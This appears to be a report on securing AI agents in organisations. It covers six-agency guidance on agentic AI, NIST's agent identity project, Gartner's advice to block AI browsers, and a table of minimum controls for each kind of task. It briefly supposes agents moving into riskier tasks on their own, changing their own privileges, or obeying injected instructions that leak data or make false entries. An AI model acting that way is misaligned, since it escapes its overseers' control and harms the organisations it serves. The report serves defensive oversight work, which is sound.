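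Blocking agents from an account is an access rule. A company that keeps payroll in a browser profile with no agent is applying least privilege strictly, using the same tools as other zero trust controls. The disagreement is over whether narrowing an agent's permissions can ever be enough.

Zero trust controls can be enough when the worst permitted action is easy to undo. An agent that can only create draft bills may create a false one, but someone can delete it before any money moves. Blocking the agent from the whole accounts system would give up that useful work for little extra safety. Many websites offer only full access, so the company has to allow or block the agent's use of the whole account, and blocking it from sensitive accounts is safer.

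### What the six agencies advise

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, dates from May 2026. Its broadest limit is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies also advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. On access, they recommend that organisations and developers:

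- give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, and refuse any agent that is not in a trusted registry
- verify identity and authorisation while the agent runs, using a central policy decision point for each request
- limit privileges to the minimum the task needs, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges
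- require a person's approval before high-impact actions, and let designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, never the agent
- start with low-risk tasks, extend access and autonomy in stages, and reverse the extension after failures

The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but do not define "low-risk". They also set out controls for high-impact actions, which seems to conflict with limiting agents to low-risk work. One way to reconcile the two is to treat approval of high-impact actions as a backstop, since the agencies want to prevent an agent permitted to do low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

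This advice is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it does not ban any product. But an agent that works in an employee's signed-in browser cannot meet the first recommendation.

The agencies treat zero trust as part of the answer and advise organisations to align their controls with NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*. Existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and cover only part of real use. The agencies say this makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Until methods and standards improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

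### NIST's concept paper and project

NIST has not yet published a practice guide for agent identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is still planning one. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out the questions for the project in February:

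| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| General | How do organisations use agents now, and what do they plan? What opportunities and risks do agents bring? How do agents differ from other software? Which technologies, protocols and standards support them, and what needs to change? |
| Identification | How can a company identify its agents, and with what information? Should that information be fixed or change with the task? Should an identity depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries? |
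| Authentication | What counts as strong authentication for an agent? How should a company issue, update and revoke its keys? |
| Authorisation | How do zero trust principles apply? Can policies change as an agent gains tools or combines data? How can a company set least privilege when it can't predict the agent's actions? How can an agent prove its authority and convey its intent? How should delegation work, and how can a company link an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions? |
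| Auditing | How can logs of an agent's actions and intent resist tampering? How can a company trace each action to a person's authorisation? |
| Prompt injection | Which controls help prevent it? What limits the damage afterwards? |

Much of the dispute over zero trust is about authorisation questions that NIST has not settled. One is about combining data. A user may have permission to read each of several files, but an agent's summary of them all could reveal something more sensitive than any single file.

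The project starts with agents used inside organisations for office work, security and software development. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first results will not help a shop decide how to handle a customer's agent.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. That description still called the demonstration project "planned", and in mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The NCCoE has released a summary of the responses and accepts feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet drafted the project description.

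Related work has moved faster. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which were still a draft when Fisher and Galluzzo wrote their post. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the same series.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The research firm Gartner took a harder line in its December 2025 report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, by Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts. Its central advice, quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, is that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". This advice is for organisations, not home users.

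According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner's main complaint was that AI browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security. The risks it listed included prompt injection, passwords lost to fake websites, and company data sent to outside AI services. Gartner also listed problems that involve no attacker, such as the browser booking the wrong flight or employees telling it to complete their security training for them. It expected some of these risks to remain and thought cautious organisations might need to block the browsers for longer.

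In February 2026, Mirolyubov, Watts and a third analyst published a guide to secure enterprise browsers, which give a company more control over what staff do on the web. An excerpt from Palo Alto Networks, which sells such a browser, includes a forecast that 30% of enterprises will use one by 2029 to improve their control of browser extensions. The guide is not a revision of the December advice.

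A complete ban is hard to define. Gartner's definition of an AI browser requires an AI sidebar and the ability to carry out tasks on websites. Thurrott's *Gartner* pointed out that Edge already fitted this description and that Chrome was heading the same way. Chrome now has a built-in agent too, so a company following Gartner's advice may have to switch off features in its standard browser as well as block products such as Comet.

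Critics also doubt that a ban addresses the right problem. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) argues that prompt injection threatens all AI agents, not only those in browsers, and that earlier bans on unapproved technology failed. That is a fair objection to treating browsers as the only danger, but a signed-in browser still gives an agent unusually broad access. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4, who considers blanket bans "rarely sustainable" and would assess the AI service behind each browser.

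The main practical objection to a ban is unapproved use. An employee who can't use an agent at work may forward documents to a personal account and use one there, where the company has no controls or logs. Leland (2026), in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*, adds that security teams already struggle to know which tools their staff use. Leland works for Island, another seller of company browsers. None of these critics measures how often staff evade a ban.

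A company can reduce evasion by accepting only managed devices and browsers for work accounts. People could still retype information at home, so it also makes sense to offer an approved agent for low-risk work. Gartner's advice is strongest for browsers that a company cannot configure or monitor. A total block is harder to justify for a managed browser with few sessions and tight limits.

### Minimum controls by task

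The table below applies this advice and evidence to four kinds of task. "Official" marks recommendations from the six agencies, and "inference" marks conclusions drawn from how the access channels and controls work. The agencies do not sort tasks this way, so matching their recommendations to each row is also a judgement.

Mara's invoice task requires reading private data and changing records. Her agent could use one token to read the three messages and another to create draft bills, while she checks the drafts and makes the payments herself. If her company classifies the invoices as sensitive, the official advice is not to use an agent for them.

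| Task | Access channel | Minimum controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public browsing | A signed-out browser or an empty profile (inference) | Filters for injected instructions, and a log of the tools used and information retrieved (official) | A misleading answer, or a leak of whatever the user put in her request (inference) |
| Reading private data | The agent's own identity (official), with a delegated, read-only token (inference) | No sensitive data. Access only to the exact resources needed, for as long as needed. Data loss prevention suited to agents (official) | An injected instruction may lead the agent to disclose what it has read (inference) |
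| Changing records | The agent's own identity (official), with a delegated token or a limited account that can only create drafts (inference) | A policy decision for each request, and a person's approval before the agent deletes critical records (official). A way to undo each change (inference) | A false entry that the permissions allow (inference) |
| Payments or administration | No direct access by default. The agent prepares the action and a person carries it out in a separate session (inference) | If the agent does act, a person's approval before each high-impact action, and credentials issued only at that moment (official). A passkey approval tied to the exact action (inference) | The person may approve a convincing but false request (inference) |
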